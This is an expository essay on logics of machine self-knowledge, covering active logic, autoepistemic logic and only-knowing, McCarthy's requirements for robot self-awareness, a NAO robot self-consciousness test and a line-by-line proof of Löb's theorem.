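| 8 | The middle man knows that the back man did not know his own colour at step 2. |
| 10 | The middle man knows that the front and middle cards are not both black. |
| 11 | The middle man knows that if my card is black, his is white. |
| 13 | The middle man did not speak at step 10. |
| 14 | He did not know at step 9 that his card was white. |
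| 15 | He did not know at step 8 that my card was black. |
| 16 | My card is not black. |
| 17 | My card is white. |

Steps 3 and 10 matter because of how fast the men think. If the back man had seen two black cards at step 1, he would have known his own colour at step 2 and announced it at step 3. Similarly, the middle man would have worked out his colour by step 9 and spoken at step 10.

The front man needs 16 premises to do this, including the others' inference rules and how long each inference takes. One premise is that the middle man always knows that "if your card is black, mine is white" follows once they rule out two black cards. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues concede that this may give the middle man too much knowledge, since he should be able to work out some of it himself. The front man's reasoning also depends on exact timing. If the middle man needed one more step than the front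 man assumes, his silence at step 10 would prove nothing, and the front man could announce the wrong colour.

### Carrying on after a contradiction

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. If the sun is shining, then the sun is shining or the moon is made of cheese. If the sun is also not shining, the moon must be made of cheese. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this the swamping problem.

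An active-logic agent avoids inferring everything from a contradiction by drawing only finitely many conclusions at each step and dropping contradictory beliefs soon after it notices them. In SL7 this takes two steps. The inheritance rule in *On the reasoning of real-world agents* is stricter and stops carrying a belief forward as soon as its negation is present. *Alma/Carne* (Purang 2001) describes an implementation in which the agent reasons about a contradiction much as it would about any other fact about the world, such as one about birds, while its unaffected inferences continue.

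The agent notices a contradiction only when it believes both a sentence and its negation. It could believe indefinitely that the window or the door is open, that the window is not open, and that the door is not open, as long as its inferences never produced such a pair.

Dropping the two contradictory beliefs also leaves their consequences in place. Suppose the robot believes the sun is shining and infers the room is heating up. If it later observes that the sun is not shining, it drops both beliefs about the sun but still believes the room is heating up. Sometimes the contradiction returns. An agent that believes q, q → r and q → ¬r can drop r and ¬r, but it will soon infer both again.

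Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues solve both problems by storing with each belief the premises that led to it. When two beliefs conflict, the agent marks them, their premises and any conclusions that depend on them as distrusted. A conclusion survives if it also has a derivation from premises that the agent still trusts. For example, suppose that the robot has a second reason to think the room is heating up, because the radiator is on:

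1. The robot believes that the sun is shining, that the radiator is on, and that either would heat the room.
2. It infers twice that the room is heating up, once from the sun and once from the radiator. It also observes that the sun is not shining.
3. It marks both beliefs about the sun as distrusted.
4. It drops the inference from the sun but keeps the one from the radiator.

They prove a recovery theorem for this system. If the agent's observations eventually stop, and none is itself about distrust, then from some step onwards the agent has no direct contradictions. This is weaker than Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's 1990 conjecture that a powerful and natural class of step logics would regain full consistency, which also rules out hidden conflicts like the one about the window and the door.

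The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent keeps the right beliefs. At step 4 the robot has no belief about whether the sun is shining, even though its latest observation may well have been correct. The agent with q, q → r and q → ¬r loses all three premises, although giving up any one would have been enough to remove the contradiction. To choose better, the agent needs to know which sources are reliable, and the designer has to supply that knowledge.

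Resolving a contradiction is not always worth the time. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis point out that if Dudley discovers one while the train is approaching, he may do best to put it aside.

### More beliefs than the agent can use

The rule for noticing ignorance quickly fills the agent's memory. In the brother example without evidence, the agent notes at step 2 that it did not believe t, h or ¬h. Each note contains another sentence that the agent does not believe. For instance, ¬B(1, h) contains B(1, h), so the rule as written makes the agent note at step 3 that it did not believe B(1, h) at step 2. The published runs leave out these further notes. With them, the agent adds 3 notes at step 2, 6 at step 3 and 11 at step 4, and the number added doubles at every later step.

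The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests treating a step as about a tenth of a second. At that speed, after two seconds the agent would be adding more than 700,000 notes per step, nearly all of them useless. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues acknowledge that the belief set can grow exponentially, and call the production of unwanted conclusions "litter-bugging". Even SL0, a much simpler system that derives only logical truths, produced so many at an early step that their IBM PC-AT slowed severely.

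One remedy is a small working memory that holds only beliefs relevant to the agent's current focus. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues prove that an agent with room for only two beliefs can eventually reach every conclusion it could reach with unlimited memory. But the proof requires rules that never retract anything, which excludes the clock. A real agent also needs a way to decide what is relevant, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

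Step numbers do not measure total effort, because in the basic system the agent applies every applicable rule to all its beliefs within one step, however many inferences that takes. The robot's conclusion that the seedlings will wilt takes two steps because it is two inferences deep, regardless of what else the robot infers at the same time. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues propose limiting how much an agent can infer per step and giving each rule a "drain factor", so that refining a plan uses more of the limit than a simple inference. L-DINF's later budgets serve a similar purpose, but neither system's logic determines how much of the limit each inference should use.

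Inconsistent beliefs are also hard to interpret. The 1990 paper interprets an agent's beliefs with a sequence of models, one for each step, and each model makes everything the agent believes at that step true. At step 3 of the brother example with t, the agent believes both h and ¬h, so no such model exists, and the semantics fails for the cases that motivated the logic.

*Thinking takes time* (1998) gives a sound and complete characterization of a version of active logic that uses modal operators. However, Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues say that a modal semantics they developed still attributes many beliefs to agents before the agents could have reached them. *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (2007), by Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, provides a semantics for that restricted setting. By then, the group had long been using its reasoning engine, ALMA, in practice.

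### Noticing that something is wrong

Michael Anderson and Perlis (2005) propose the metacognitive loop, a more general strategy for handling contradictions and other anomalies. The system notes that something is wrong, assesses the anomaly, and guides a response into place. The response may include changing the components the system uses to make decisions.

Suppose the household robot expects the room to cool after it closes the shutter, but the temperature keeps rising. It notes the failed expectation and considers whether the thermometer is broken, the shutter is stuck, or the radiator is on. Depending on the answer, it might ask for a repair, try the shutter again, or revise its rule about what heats the room.

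Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, added such monitoring and control to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. The aim was perturbation tolerance, meaning that the program keeps performing adequately after an unexpected change. Without monitoring, a learner may keep choosing actions that used to earn rewards after the rewards have moved elsewhere. According to the paper, monitoring its own decisions and performance, and making targeted changes in response, can be important in helping a system cope. This supports self-monitoring in general more than it supports active logic, because a learner can detect a fall in its rewards without having any sentences about its own inferences.

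Researchers are still building systems of this kind. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a control loop that monitors whether learning is stable, restricts it when it is not, and restores trust afterwards. The loop regulates whether the system learns at all, and designers can add it to existing learning algorithms. Its emphasis on recovery addresses a problem that also appears in active logic, where an agent may distrust a true belief and have no way to get it back.

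Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, reviewed 36 architectures that store records of their own processing. These records range from symbolic traces of events to numerical measures of arousal, and the systems use them for tasks such as diagnosing errors and repairing themselves. The researchers found promising results for adaptability, explainability and performance, but the evidence is hard to compare across systems because there are no shared standards or benchmarks. They also found that many designers start from human psychology, ignore earlier architectures, and so keep reinventing the same methods.

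In one of its examples, a household robot plans to wash the laundry and dry it outdoors because the forecast is sunny. When the forecast changes to rain, the robot can use its record of past reasoning to trace which decisions depended on the old forecast and revise only those.

### Active logic or L-DINF?

Costantini and Pitoni say that L-DINF and active logic both assume a long-term and a short-term memory, but name two important differences. Unlike L-DINF, active logic does not treat explicit belief and background knowledge as different attitudes. L-DINF also has several kinds of mental action that they argue active logic had not explored, and it requires agents to be aware of whether they have the resources to perform them.

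L-DINF is less realistic as an account of reasoning because its separate background knowledge is closed under logical consequence, whereas an active-logic agent believes only what it has observed or inferred. As for mental actions, designers can give an active-logic agent any inference rules they like, and SL7 already has rules that L-DINF lacks for noticing the time, ignorance and contradictions. L-DINF represents choice better, because its agent has a list of inferences it could make, while a basic active-logic agent makes every inference its rules allow.

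Active logic represents more of the agent's own reasoning. Its agent can explicitly believe that it lacked a particular belief at step 2 without also believing every other truth about itself, as an L-DINF agent would. It can do this because active logic stores beliefs as separate sentences. The version that stores premises can also support faithful explanations. The robot can look up why it believes that the room is heating up, and it can stop citing the sun once it distrusts that premise.

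L-DINF is better at stating what an agent could infer but has not, because SL7 has no counterpart to L-DINF's operator ♦. A designer could still help the robot predict its own inferences by borrowing a premise from the wise men puzzle, where the front man assumes that anyone who believes α and α → β will believe β one step later. If the robot applied this premise to itself and recorded its beliefs at each step, it could work out that believing p, p → q and q → r at step 1 leads to believing r at step 3.

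But the robot would get this answer at step 4 at the earliest, one step after concluding that the seedlings will wilt, because reasoning about the two inferences takes longer than making them. It could use the answer to tell its owner how many steps the conclusion took, but not to decide beforehand whether those steps were worth taking.

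## Concluding something from not knowing it: autoepistemic logic and a robot test

An active-logic agent looks up what it believed one step ago and draws conclusions from what is missing. Autoepistemic logic describes the beliefs such reasoning would reach with unlimited time. Moore designed it in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985) as a model of an ideally rational agent that reasons about its own beliefs. The logic covers Moore's brother example, but it has no clock and no limit on memory.

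Moore wanted to account for nonmonotonic reasoning, in which people withdraw a conclusion when they learn more. In ordinary logic, extra premises never remove a conclusion. But an agent that concludes something from not knowing a fact may have to withdraw that conclusion when it learns the fact. Moore thought the nonmonotonic logics of Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle had peculiarities that kept them from quite capturing this idea.

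### A set of beliefs that describes itself

Autoepistemic logic adds one operator, L, to propositional logic, where Lφ means that the agent believes φ. These beliefs are closed under logical consequence, like background knowledge K, but they may be false, like explicit belief B.

Let Σ be the agent's premises and Δ the set of everything it believes. Δ is a stable expansion of Σ if

Δ = Th(Σ ∪ {Lφ : φ ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ Δ})

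The right side starts with the premises and adds Lφ for every sentence φ the agent believes and ¬Lφ for every sentence φ it does not believe. Th then takes all the logical consequences of this collection, treating each Lφ as an unanalysed statement like "it is raining". The equation holds if the result is the set Δ that the agent began with. Such an agent believes whatever follows from its premises together with the facts about its own beliefs, and nothing else.

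An agent of this kind has perfect introspection. *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) lists the three conditions under which Robert Stalnaker called a set of beliefs stable: it is closed under consequence, it contains Lα whenever it contains α, and it contains ¬Lα whenever it lacks α. The last two are the introspection principles of S5. The truth principle is missing, so the agent can be wrong about the shutter. As long as its beliefs are consistent, though, it can't be wrong about what it believes. If two such agents agree on every fact about the world, they also agree on every sentence containing L.

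Since Δ appears on both sides of the equation, nobody can find it just by starting from the premises and adding consequences. The agent has to know what it does not believe before it can finish working out what it believes. Ilkka Niemelä found a finite test, which Creignou, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Autoepistemic Logic*, describe:

1. List every sentence of the form Lφ that occurs in the premises.
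2. For each one, guess either Lφ or ¬Lφ, and add the guesses to the premises.
3. Check that φ follows wherever the guess was Lφ and does not follow wherever it was ¬Lφ.

Each set of guesses that passes corresponds to exactly one stable expansion.

### One expansion, two or none

Three premises, each used as the agent's only information, show what can happen. Each contains only Lp, so there are two guesses to test:

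| Premise | Guess Lp | Guess ¬Lp | Stable expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬Lp → q | fails, because p does not follow | passes, because p does not follow | one |
| Lp → p | passes, because p follows | passes, because p does not follow | two |
| ¬Lp → p | fails, because p does not follow | fails, because p follows | none |

The first premise is a typical default. Suppose the household robot believes "if I do not believe that the owner is away tonight, she will be home by six". Nothing supports the belief that she is away, so the robot does not believe it and concludes that she will be home by six. If she then sends a message that she is away tonight, the robot adds that fact, p, to its premises. Now only the guess Lp passes, and the robot no longer has a reason to expect her by six. The robot's reference to its own beliefs causes no trouble here because the conclusion, q, does not affect whether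 it believes p.

The second premise, "if I believe that the seedlings are healthy, they are healthy", allows the robot's belief to support itself. In one expansion the robot has no opinion about the seedlings, and in the other it believes they are healthy only because it believes so. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) describes the second expansion as ungrounded in the premises.

Few people would call an agent ideally rational if it believed something on these grounds. Raymond Reiter's default logic, a rival to Moore's, avoids the problem because a rule that yields p only once the agent has derived p can't be used to derive p in the first place. In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue that Reiter's logic is itself a good account of autoepistemic reasoning.

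For the third premise, suppose the owner tells the robot, "If you do not believe that a visitor is coming today, one is coming." If the robot does not believe that a visitor is coming, the premise implies that one is, so an ideal agent has to believe it. But once the robot believes it, the premise no longer supports that belief. The robot cannot resolve this by believing everything, contradictions included. Creignou and colleagues prove that the set of all sentences is a stable expansion only if the premises contradict the assumption that the agent believes every φ for which Lφ occurs in them, and this premise is consistent with that assumption.

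The owner's statement may well be true, for instance if a visitor arrives and the robot had no idea. The problem arises only when an agent that reflects perfectly on its beliefs has no other information. If the robot also sees a visitor at the gate, it has independent support for p, and there is one stable expansion again. The loop comes from requiring the robot's beliefs to describe themselves completely. The statement does not mention itself, unlike the sentences behind the classical paradoxes of self-reference.

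Reasoning in time steps avoids this loop. Suppose an active-logic agent has the rule "if it is now step x and I did not believe p at step x−1, then p". At step 2 it notes that it did not believe p at step 1, and at step 3 it infers p. It keeps this belief from then on and can consistently remember that it once lacked it. Moore's agent cannot do this because its ignorance and its conclusion must both hold in a single final state.

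Several expansions can also arise without any self-supporting beliefs. Adapting an example from *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, suppose the robot accepts three premises:

- If I do not believe that the owner is at work, she is shopping.
- If I do not believe that she is shopping, she is at work.
- If I believe that she is at work or shopping, the house is empty.

In one expansion the robot believes that she is shopping, and in the other that she is at work. In both, it concludes that the house is empty. A cautious agent accepts only what holds in every expansion, so it would believe the house is empty but have no opinion on where she is. A bold agent would pick one expansion and might look for her in the wrong place.

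### Too much reasoning for a real agent

Deciding whether a set of premises has a stable expansion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it one level above NP, the class that contains ordinary satisfiability. The problem is no harder than that because, in Niemelä's test, a program guesses which sentences the agent believes, then checks the guesses with a solver for logical consequence. With 30 different sentences of the form Lφ in the premises, there are more than a billion combinations of guesses, and checking each one may itself be hard.

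Georg Gottlob proved that the problem is this hard by encoding questions of the form "is there a choice of x that makes ψ true whatever y is?" For example, x could be the position of a switch and y the weather. The premises are Lx ↔ x and Lψ. The first allows the agent to believe either that the switch is on or that it is off. Under the second, the agent believes ψ, so ψ has to follow from whichever belief it adopts about the switch. An expansion therefore exists if and only if some position of the switch makes ψ true in every kind of weather.

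Creignou and colleagues looked for simpler languages that make the problem easier. Removing "not" does not help if "and" and "or" remain, because "I believe x, or y" has the same effect as "if I do not believe x, then y". The problem is NP-complete when "or" is the only connective, and easy when "and" is. But a language with only "and" cannot express a default, so it loses most of what the logic is for. If the premises may use "all" and "some", no algorithm can decide the problem in every case.

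A robot with a deadline has to stop reasoning early, which is dangerous in autoepistemic logic. When a robot stops an ordinary deduction early, it misses some conclusions, but those it has reached still follow from its premises. If it instead stops searching for a proof of p and assumes ¬Lp, it may reach a conclusion that its premises do not support. Suppose it has the rule "if I do not believe that closing the shutter harms anything, I close it", and it would take two steps to deduce from its premises that closing the shutter harms the seedlings. If the robot searches for only one step, it does not find the harm and closes the shutter.

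An agent using active logic accepts this risk and can change its mind later. Another option is to write the premises as a logic program that software can run. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) surveys logic programs whose rules can refer to what is known, and shows that one class of them captures autoepistemic logic. This gives designers a practical notation, but the worst cases are still as hard to compute.

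### What McCarthy wanted a robot to know about itself

Moore's agent knows exactly what it believes, but the logic does not represent where a belief came from or what the agent can do. John McCarthy wanted robots to know much more about themselves. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he counted a program as conscious of itself if it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind, and he concluded that a robot would need "quite a lot" of these facts to do the jobs people give it.

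He summarised the requirements in a review from the same year, *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), and again in *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1997). Besides the state of its body and power supply, a robot should be able to form sentences about the following:

| Subject | What the household robot might state |
|---|---|
| Its past beliefs, observations and actions | "At noon I believed that the room was warming up." |
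| Its goals and how they are connected | "I am closing the shutter in order to cool the room." |
| Its intentions | "I intend to open the shutter at six, so I need not plan for a dark evening." |
| How it reached its beliefs | "I believe that the room is warming up because I saw the sun." |
| Why it lacks a belief | "I do not believe that the seedlings will wilt because I never considered the light." |
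| Its whole state of mind up to now | "Everything I have planned today assumes that the forecast was right." |
| What it can achieve | "I can move the shutter, but I cannot water the plants." |

A program must also be able to observe the information it stores. Many programs keep a stack of subgoals and work through it, but McCarthy wanted the stack to be "observable and not merely obeyable". He made a similar complaint about reason maintenance systems, which recorded the premises behind each belief, but not as sentences that the program could reason with. In a later abstract of his 1995 paper, McCarthy defined conscious information as information that a robot can observe, gaining conscious knowledge about it by doing so.

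None of the systems covered so far meets all the requirements. Active logic meets those about past beliefs and their origins, and L-DINF partly covers what an agent can achieve.

In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), McCarthy doubted that "I am aware that I am aware" has much use by itself. He preferred conditional self-knowledge, such as a machine knowing that it will notice if its battery is low, or that it might not notice because a sensor is broken. The second is especially practical, since a robot that knows about the broken sensor can recharge on a schedule. An ideally introspective agent could never say that it might fail to notice one of its own beliefs.

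He also wanted programs to detect when their reasoning was going badly. For example, he wished the theorem prover SNARK could detect that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. Alternatively, a supervising program might find too many redundant intermediate results and restart the prover with a restriction on the sentences it may generate.

### How a robot can infer that it does not know

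McCarthy's robot often has to conclude that it cannot answer a question from memory, so that it can look elsewhere. Suppose it needs Mary's telephone number. If it knows the number, or can get it by some procedure, ordinary deduction will usually show this. Showing that it does not know the number is harder, because the robot has to establish that no number follows from its beliefs.

An inconsistent theory implies every sentence, so proving that one sentence does not follow from a theory also proves that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy avoided this problem by using relative consistency, a method Gödel applied to set theory in 1940. The robot assumes that its beliefs are consistent and proves from this assumption that a certain sentence does not follow from them.

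For Mary's number, the argument could run as follows:

1. Assume that the robot's beliefs are consistent, so that there is some possible situation in which they are all true.
2. Change Mary's number in that situation and leave everything else alone.
3. No stored belief depends on Mary's number, so all of them are still true.
4. The beliefs are therefore compatible with two different numbers, so no particular number follows from them.

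The robot should now look in a directory. Step 3 is the difficult one. For example, if the memory contains the rule "everyone in the office has a number starting with 72", and Mary works there, the robot must choose a new number that also starts with 72. McCarthy expected the argument to avoid the complications Gödel faced in the cases of most interest to AI. The argument also means the robot doesn't have to try every possible proof.

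### "This is all I know"

Step 3 also requires the robot to know that it has examined all its beliefs. If another file lists Mary's number, the argument fails. In his 1990 study *All I know*, Hector Levesque made it possible to express the missing premise by adding an operator O to the language, where Oα means that α is all the agent knows.

Lα is true if α holds in every world the agent considers possible. Oα also requires that the agent consider possible every world where α holds. An agent that only knows α has therefore ruled out exactly the worlds where α is false.

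Let α be "Tom's number is 4417". Lα implies nothing about whether the robot believes that Mary's number is 5208, since the robot may have further information. Oα implies that the robot does not believe this, because the robot considers possible all the worlds in which Tom's number is 4417, and Mary's number varies among them.

The same method works for defaults. An agent that believes ¬Lp → q need not believe q, because it may also believe p. Now suppose that ¬Lp → q is all it knows. If it believed p, the formula would be true in every world, including worlds where p is false. The agent would then have to consider those worlds possible, which contradicts its believing p. So it does not believe p, the formula is true in exactly the worlds where q is true, and the agent believes q.

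*Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) reports that Levesque proved that the beliefs of an agent who only knows α are precisely a stable expansion of α. There are therefore two ways of only knowing Lp → p, and nobody can only know ¬Lp → p, which agrees with Moore's definition. Moore stated his fixed-point equation from outside the agent's language, and Levesque made it expressible within that language. The agent can prove the sentence "If this is all I know, then I believe q", and learning more does not refute it, because new information only makes the condition false.

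A robot can draw conclusions from Oα by deduction, but something has to establish that Oα is true. If the robot's beliefs are stored in a belief base, a program can read off the complete list, and it has to do so again whenever the list changes. The deductions are no easier to compute than before, since by Levesque's theorem deciding whether Oα can be true is the same problem as deciding whether α has a stable expansion.

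*Multi-Agent Only Knowing* extends the theorem to several agents. This lets the care robot Anne infer that Bob does not know what a green lamp means if she believes that the red half of the code is all he knows.

### Three robots and five pills

A robot can also find out about itself by doing something and observing the result. The philosopher Luciano Floridi based a test of self-consciousness on this idea, which is a harder variant of the wise men puzzle. Three robots each receive one of five pills, of which three are harmless and two leave a robot unable to speak. The robots cannot tell the pills apart. A tester asks each robot which pill it received and accepts an answer only with a proof.

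Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, built a version of this in 2015, first in a simulated world and then with three NAO robots, which are small humanoids. Taps on sensors in the robots' heads took the place of pills:

1. The experimenters connected the robots to a theorem prover and gave them the rules of the game.
2. They tapped each robot on the head. Two of the robots were now mute, but none of the three knew which.
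3. The tester asked, "Which pill did you receive?" Each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a silencing pill.
4. All three failed, and each tried to say "I don't know". Only the robot that could still speak, R3, made a sound.
5. R3 heard itself, added this fact to its knowledge and tried the proof again. This time it succeeded, apologised and announced that it now knew it had not received a silencing pill.

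The proof uses the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus, a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation that can also represent when events happen. A sentence's meaning in this logic is defined by its role in proofs instead of by possible worlds. The logic has a term, I*, for an agent's first-person thoughts about itself, because someone can believe "I have a red mark on my forehead" without believing it of any named person.

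Let d stand for "R3 took a silencing pill at time t2" and s for "R3 said 'I don't know' at time t4". Simplified, the proof has four lines:

| Line | What R3 knows at t4 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d → ¬s | All the robots know that a robot cannot speak after taking a silencing pill, and t4 is later than t2. |
| 2 | s | R3 heard itself. |
| 3 | If it knows p → ¬q and also knows q, it knows ¬p | This is a general premise about what the robots know. |
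| 4 | ¬d | This follows from lines 1 to 3. |

R3 also knows that it received either a silencing pill or a placebo, so it could then conclude that it got a placebo.

R3 could have learned the same thing by saying "good morning" instead of "I don't know", because line 1 holds for any utterance. R3's ignorance caused it to speak, but the proof starts from the fact that it spoke, whereas in autoepistemic logic the ignorance itself is a premise.

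The two mute robots could have used such a premise. Each had tried to speak and had no belief that it succeeded. With the rule "if I tried to speak and do not believe that I spoke, I am mute", each could have inferred that it had received a silencing pill. The experiment's premises do not include this rule, so the mute robots learned nothing from their silence.

The dates in the proof are slightly awkward. The prover was asked what R3 knew at t4, and the second attempt shows that R3 knew at t4 that it had not taken a silencing pill. By these dates, R3 was wrong when it said at t4 that it did not know. Active logic would avoid this by dating the new knowledge at least one step after the utterance.

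### Self-directed inference without consciousness

The experiment shows that a physical robot can correctly infer its own condition from something it has just done, and can revise an earlier answer as a result. For this self-directed inference, R3 used a general rule about robots, evidence about one of its own actions, and a proof that people can check.

How much R3 recognised about itself is less clear, because its designers supplied the most interesting premise. Before line 2, the robot has to perceive a voice and realise that the voice is its own. In the simulation, the program gave R3 the premise that it had said "I don't know", and a person had to type the question again to start the new proof. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that this premise stands in for a complex perceptual process that they did not set out to model. The premise also refers to "I", whereas the question was about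 R3. None of the proof's listed premises states that the two are the same, so the link presumably comes from the program or from the logic's other rules.

An earlier robot by the same group, Cogito, passed the mirror test in a similar way. In that test, an animal or robot has to notice in a mirror that it has a mark on its own head. Here too the designers wrote the rule for self-recognition, an axiom that any agent that twice makes the same movements as Cogito at the same time is Cogito's reflection. Cogito waved left, waved right, concluded from this axiom that it was looking at itself, and wiped the red mark off its forehead.

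Bringsjord and colleagues aimed to reproduce the logical structure of self-consciousness, which they regard as necessary for a robot that can discuss blame and responsibility with people. They do not present this work as evidence of consciousness. In a disclaimer, the paper says Bringsjord does not believe the robots are self-conscious. In his view, true self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it feels like to be the subject, and no mere machine can have that. He calls the robots "zombies" that engineers can build to pass tests, though the paper acknowledges that some of his co-authors may disagree.

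The test leaves the question open even for someone who does not share Bringsjord's view of machines. A tester who hears R3 speak can use the same rule to prove, without access to R3's mind, that R3 did not take a silencing pill. R3's own proof differs only in that R3 is both the speaker and the reasoner, and a short program can handle that without feeling anything.

McCarthy would have agreed about the engineering but not about what is missing. In *Todd Moody's Zombies* he treated consciousness as a collection of interacting processes, each of which a designer can study and build. He expected robots to need something with many of the intellectual qualities of human consciousness, and he expected a useful "pseudo-consciousness" to have all the observable features of the real thing, including the robot's reports about itself. On that view, R3 has one small component of self-consciousness and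 lacks most of the others. Bringsjord's view implies that adding the others would make R3 more capable but still a zombie. No version of the pill test could settle the disagreement, since both men expect a well-built robot to pass.

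## What a consistent reasoner cannot prove about itself: Löb's theorem

McCarthy's robot has to assume that its beliefs are consistent before it can show that it does not know Mary's telephone number. It cannot prove that they are consistent, however good its theorem prover is. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why. The theorem also limits what a reasoner can prove about the truth of its future conclusions, which matters to any agent that revises its own program or hands its work to another agent.

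### Smullyan's reasoners

The logician Raymond Smullyan approached these limits through stories about people who reason about their own beliefs. His paper *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* (1986) draws on what he called a "complete parallelism" between logicians who believe things and formal systems that prove them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) takes this remark as a starting point. Let □P mean that a reasoner believes P or, if the reasoner is a program, that it can prove P from its axioms. Like background knowledge, these beliefs include everything that follows from them, however long the proof, but they may be false.

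Smullyan ranks reasoners by how much they know about themselves. Each type has all the abilities of the types before it:

| Type | What is new | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It believes every tautology, and it believes Q whenever it believes P and P → Q. | |
| 2 | It believes that its beliefs are closed in this way. | It believes □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). |
| 3 | Whenever it believes something, it believes that it does. | If it believes P, it believes □P. |
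| 4 | It believes that it has this habit. | It believes □P → □□P. |

The abilities added at types 2, 3 and 4 are the three derivability conditions, which correspond to closure, necessitation and positive introspection in the standard logic of knowledge. The derivability conditions do not include the truth principle, □P → P.

Many of the stories take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose an islander tells a type 3 reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k stand for "he is a knight". Since he is a knight if and only if his statement is true, the reasoner believes k ↔ ¬□k. If it ever believed k, it would infer ¬□k from this equivalence and believe □k because of its habit, so its beliefs would be inconsistent.

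If it believed ¬k instead, it would also believe □k. Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner "stable" if it never believes □P without believing P. A stable reasoner would therefore believe both k and ¬k, so a reasoner that is consistent and stable never believes either one. The same argument applied to a formal system is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

A program that can do arithmetic can construct sentences like the islander's itself, because it can use numbers as names for formulas. For any property that its language can express, such as "I cannot prove it", let α(x) be the formula "putting the name of formula x into x gives a sentence with this property". Putting the name of α into α produces a sentence which states that the sentence produced in exactly this way, namely itself, has the property. This is the diagonalisation lemma. In Bolander's formulation,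 for every property γ there is a sentence β such that basic arithmetic proves β ↔ γ('β'), where 'β' is the name of β.

### The proof, line by line

Löb's theorem applies to any type 4 reasoner that can construct sentences in this way. If such a reasoner can prove □P → P ("if I can prove P, then P"), it can prove P.

Let P be "the seedlings are healthy", and suppose the household robot has □P → P as a premise. Diagonalisation gives a sentence L equivalent to "if I can prove L, then the seedlings are healthy".

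| Line | What the robot proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | diagonalisation |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | necessitation, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | closure, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | closure, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | positive introspection |
| 6 | □L → □P | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | the premise |
| 8 | □L → P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | lines 1 and 8 |
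| 10 | □L | necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

In the first six lines, the robot uses only what it knows about its own rules to show that if L is provable, so is P. Combining this with the premise gives line 8, which is equivalent to L. The robot has therefore proved L, and P follows, so it concludes that the seedlings are healthy without looking at them.

In autoepistemic logic, an agent with the same premise, Lp → p, could either believe p or have no opinion, because its language had no sentence like the robot's L. Once the robot can construct L, accepting that its belief about the seedlings would be true commits it to that belief.

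Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Gödel's sentence amounts to "I am not provable". Henkin asked whether a sentence H that amounts to "I am provable" is provable. Since H ↔ □H is provable, so is □H → H, and by Löb's theorem H is provable too.

### Why it cannot prove its own consistency

Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as "0 = 1 and 0 ≠ 1". A reasoner is consistent if it cannot prove ⊥, so the statement of its consistency is ¬□⊥. In classical logic this is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the premise of Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of P. A reasoner of this kind that proves its own consistency can therefore prove ⊥, which makes it inconsistent. This result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

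As the case of Mary's number showed, a reasoner that proves a sentence does not follow from its beliefs also proves that those beliefs are consistent. Negative introspection therefore fails completely for provability. A consistent reasoner of this kind is ignorant of many things, but without further assumptions it can never prove that it is ignorant of any of them.

Negative introspection therefore fails completely for provability. There are many statements that a consistent reasoner of this kind cannot prove, but without further assumptions, it can never prove that a particular statement is one of them.

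### What it can still prove

A reasoner can still know its own rules, and the proof of Löb's theorem depends on the robot knowing them. A program can even contain a complete description of itself, though this doesn't guarantee that it can work out everything about its future behaviour. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use a theorem by Stephen Kleene to construct a program that recovers its own source code and simulates itself running. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a proposed change would improve such a program.

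The robot can also prove facts about particular inferences. If it can prove in two steps that the seedlings will wilt, it can prove that this two-step proof exists. If a sentence has no proof shorter than 1,000 symbols, the robot can prove that too by checking every shorter string of symbols, though for most sentences the check would not finish before the seedlings wilted. So Löb's theorem does not prevent the robot from proving statements like L-DINF's "I can infer this in two steps" or "I cannot infer it in one".

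The robot can prove a limited form of its own reliability. For any particular number n, it can prove "if I have a proof of P with at most n symbols, then P" by searching all proofs up to that length. If it finds a proof of P, then P follows, and otherwise the statement is trivially true. But it cannot prove "if I have a proof of P of any length, then P" unless it can already prove P.

The reasoner can also prove conditional statements such as "if I am consistent, I will never believe the islander is a knight", and it may be able to prove that a weaker reasoner is consistent. In the *Handbook of Proof Theory*, Japaridze and de Jongh (1998) point out that positive results accompanied Gödel's negative ones from the beginning, since formal systems do better in restricted areas of mathematics.

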